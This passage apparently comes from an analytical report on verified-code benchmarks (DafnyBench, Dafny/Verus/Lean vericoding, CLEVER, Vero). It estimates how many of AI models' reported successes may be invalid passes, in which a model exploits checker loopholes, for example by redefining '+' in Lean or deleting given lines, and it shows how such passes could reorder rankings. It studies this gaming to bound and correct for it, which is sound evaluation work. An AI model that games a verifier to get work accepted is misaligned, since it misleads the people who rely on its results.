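Rerunning an experiment is a poor substitute for saved answers. Bursuc and colleagues spent about $25,000 on model access, and a second run would produce different programs. They point out that 100 random tasks are enough to reproduce a large difference, such as GPT-5's 38.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12.7% on FVAPPS. A sample of that size is much less useful for studying rare events. If 2% of successes were invalid, 100 tasks would yield an average of at most two invalid passes, and often none.

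### The corrected rate

If q is the share of reported successes that are invalid, then

corrected rate = reported rate × (1 − q)

Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.5% of the Dafny vericoding tasks. If 2% of those successes were invalid, the corrected rate would be 67.5% × 0.98, or about 66.2%.

This formula counts every invalid pass as a failure, but most of these benchmarks stop at the first accepted answer. If the checker had rejected a shortcut, the model might have found a valid proof on its next attempt. The corrected rate is therefore a lower estimate of what the same model would have scored under a stricter checker.

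DafnyBench provides little evidence for limiting q. The 26.9% of its files that verify without hints are almost certainly valid passes for any model that solves them, but this only limits the invalid share of Claude Opus 4.1's successes to about 70%, which is implausibly high. Applying the 2.9% from the SEVerA comparison would reduce the model's success rate from 89.2% to about 86.7%. This is a guess, because the 2.9% comes from a different system's answers. The share could also be far higher where accepted answers feed back into the model, as AlphaVerus's experiment without filters showed.

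### How much a clean sample can rule out

Bursuc and colleagues inspected at most 125 answers from the vericoding benchmark and found no cheating that their checker had missed, which puts a limit on how many of its reported successes may be invalid. The sample had five answers from each source, or 40 per language, plus at most five from FVAPPS.

A clean sample doesn't mean that q is zero. If n answers are drawn at random, the chance that none of them is invalid is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

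q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives a limit of 2.4% for n = 125 and 7.2% for the 40 answers in one language. Claude Opus 4.1's Dafny rate would fall from 67.5% to 65.9% at the 2.4% limit and to 62.6% at the 7.2% limit.

The 2.4% limit pools results from all three languages. The limit for a single language is safer, because the languages have different trusted constructs and Bursuc and colleagues wrote a different set of checks for each. A gap in the Verus checks would not show up in the Dafny or Lean answers.

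Even that limit is too low, because every source had the same weight in the sample. Based on the published success rates, the nine models produced about 11,400 successful Dafny answers. About 3,200 of these came from APPS and 2,900 from NumPy Triple, which together make up more than half of the total, but only ten of the 40 inspected answers came from these two sources. The models produced only about six successful answers on the Verus BigNum tasks, and the inspection covered five of them.

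Suppose all the invalid Dafny passes came from APPS and NumPy Triple, with the same invalid share in each. The ten clean answers from those sources only rule out an invalid share above 26%. The two sources make up 53% of the successes, so the invalid share overall could be as high as about 14%, nearly twice the limit for a simple random sample. Claude Opus 4.1's corrected success rate would then be about 58%. For a single source with five clean answers, the upper limit is 45%.

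The imbalance is even greater in Lean. At least one model solved about 1,670 FVAPPS tasks and about 630 tasks from all the other sources combined, but FVAPPS contributed at most five of the inspected answers.

The sample also mixes nine models, with an average of four or five answers per model in each language. That is too few to judge any one model reliably, and a model that cheats more than the others could easily go unnoticed.

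All these limits assume that a reader recognizes every invalid pass they see. An edit that redefines `+` in Lean, for example, is easy to overlook in a long file. If readers noticed only half of the invalid passes, the 2.4% would become about 4.8%. Automated reviewers miss errors too. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, property-based tests caught errors in two generated specifications that a language-model judge had approved.

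The limits do not cover weak or badly translated specifications, which affected roughly 24% of the inspected successes. That share combines all three languages, and most of the problems were in Verus and Lean, so it would be a mistake to multiply a published rate by 0.76 to allow for such specifications.

### DafnyBench's 91% ceiling

DafnyBench's broken task files provide further evidence. If 70 of the 782 files do not compile and a model may only add hints, it seems that no model can solve more than 712 tasks, or 91.0%. But the seven models in the 2025 re-run together solved 96.8%, or about 757. Assuming the re-run used the same files that Banerjee and colleagues checked, at least 45 of the solved tasks must be ones they found broken. If the models did as well on the broken files as on the rest, the number would be about 68.

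There are three possible explanations.

The least likely explanation is that someone had repaired the files. Bursuc and colleagues say they used the original dataset, and Tan, who worked on the re-run, writes that it kept the original prompts and evaluation criteria. Banerjee and colleagues still described the files as broken in January 2026, several months later, but they may have worked from an older copy, or the repair may have been private.

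The models repaired the broken files by adding text. In the example that Banerjee and colleagues print, a model can do this by restoring the missing first line of the invariant or by putting comment marks around the leftover lines. If all 70 files broke in this way, the true ceiling on the success rate is 100%.

The models changed or deleted given lines. Deleting the leftover text makes the file compile again. The deletion disobeys the prompt but does not violate DafnyBench's three success conditions.

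The published descriptions do not show whether any of this happened, so it remains an inference. The saved answers to the 70 files would settle it. Even if the third explanation is right, the successes could still be valid proofs. The leftover text was never part of the original program, so a model that removes it and then writes sound invariants has proved what the task's designers intended.

Leaving out the broken files would also make little difference to the union score. It would remove at most 70 successes, so the models would still have solved at least 687 of the remaining 712 tasks, or 96.5%. The ceiling argument is more useful as a warning that models may edit the given text unnoticed. DafnyBench's conditions don't distinguish edits that repair a file from edits that weaken a program.

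A few reference programs may have other faults. Zeng and colleagues examined 14 problematic programs from dafny-synthesis, the source of 164 of DafnyBench's tasks. Two failed to verify because of implementation errors or timeouts. The other 12 had postconditions too weak to determine the result, so a model that alters the code has more ways to pass.

### Tasks that no model can solve

Errors in a benchmark can also make a score too low. If no program satisfies a task's specification, a model can't pass without using a loophole, and the failure counts against the model even though the error is in the benchmark.

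*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole verified software repositories, has a procedure for such cases. An agent that cannot complete a task may instead submit a machine-checked proof that the task is faulty. It can prove that:

- the reference program does not meet its specifications
- no program can satisfy a particular specification
- the specifications contradict each other, even though a program could satisfy each one separately

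For example, a program can return a result above n or below n, but not both at once. *Vero*'s designers used these proofs to correct the benchmark while building it.

Sosso and colleagues used a looser version of this idea on CLEVER, letting agents report an error in a task if they supported the claim with an argument or a counterexample. In its first run on specifications, Claude reported errors in the reference for 66 tasks. People need to review such reports, whereas the verifier can check a proof in *Vero*, but reporting an error gives an agent an honest alternative to using a loophole to get a proof accepted. CLEVER's harness confirmed all but one of the successes that agents reported on tasks it could score. In the exception, a faulty test rejected a correct solution.

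Faulty tasks change the denominator of the success rate. If u is the share of tasks that no model can solve honestly, then

corrected rate on solvable tasks = reported rate × (1 − q) / (1 − u)

On VERINA, for example, Numina-Lean-Agent proved 159 theorems, which is 84.1% of all 189 tasks but 86.9% of the 183 left after removing the six faulty ones. When q and u are equal, the two corrections cancel out, so a published score can be about right even though it includes some invalid passes.

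### How little it takes to reorder a ranking

If the same share of every model's passes were invalid, removing them would lower all the scores in proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking would change only if some models had a larger share than others, which is plausible because models differ in how readily they take shortcuts.

On the Dafny vericoding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 67.5% and GPT-5 mini 66.9%. The difference of 0.6 points is 14 of the 2,334 tasks. (It would be 13 with the 2,161 tasks that Tan gives as the basis for these rates, and adding up the published rates for each source gives about 28.) The two models would be tied if 14 more of Claude's successes than of GPT-5 mini's were invalid. That is under 1% of Claude's successes, well within every limit above, and even 28 would be less than 2%.

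The table shows what share of the leading model's successes would have to be invalid to erase its lead, assuming all of the other model's successes are valid.

| Tasks | Leader | Other model | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny vericoding | Claude Opus 4.1: 67.5% | GPT-5 mini: 66.9% | 0.9% |
| Dafny vericoding | Claude Opus 4.1: 67.5% | GPT-5: 66.1% | 2.1% |
| Dafny vericoding | Claude Opus 4.1: 67.5% | Claude Sonnet 4: 64.6% | 4.3% |
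| DafnyBench, 2025 re-run | Claude Opus 4.1: 89.2% | Claude Sonnet 4: 85.2% | 4.5% |
| Verus vericoding | GPT-5: 30.9% | Claude Opus 4.1: 24.6% | 20% |
| Lean vericoding, without FVAPPS | GPT-5: 17.9% | Claude Sonnet 4: 11.9% | 34% |

Only widespread cheating by GPT-5 in particular would overturn its leads in Verus and Lean. The top four places in Dafny are much less certain, even without any cheating, because the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about one percentage point.

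Reading answers by hand would be a slow way to settle how the models rank on Dafny. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.9% of one model's successes are invalid, a reader would have to check more than 330 of them, chosen at random, and find none invalid. Running a stricter checker on all of the model's roughly 1,575 successes would take much less human effort, but this is possible only if Bursuc and colleagues still have the programs.
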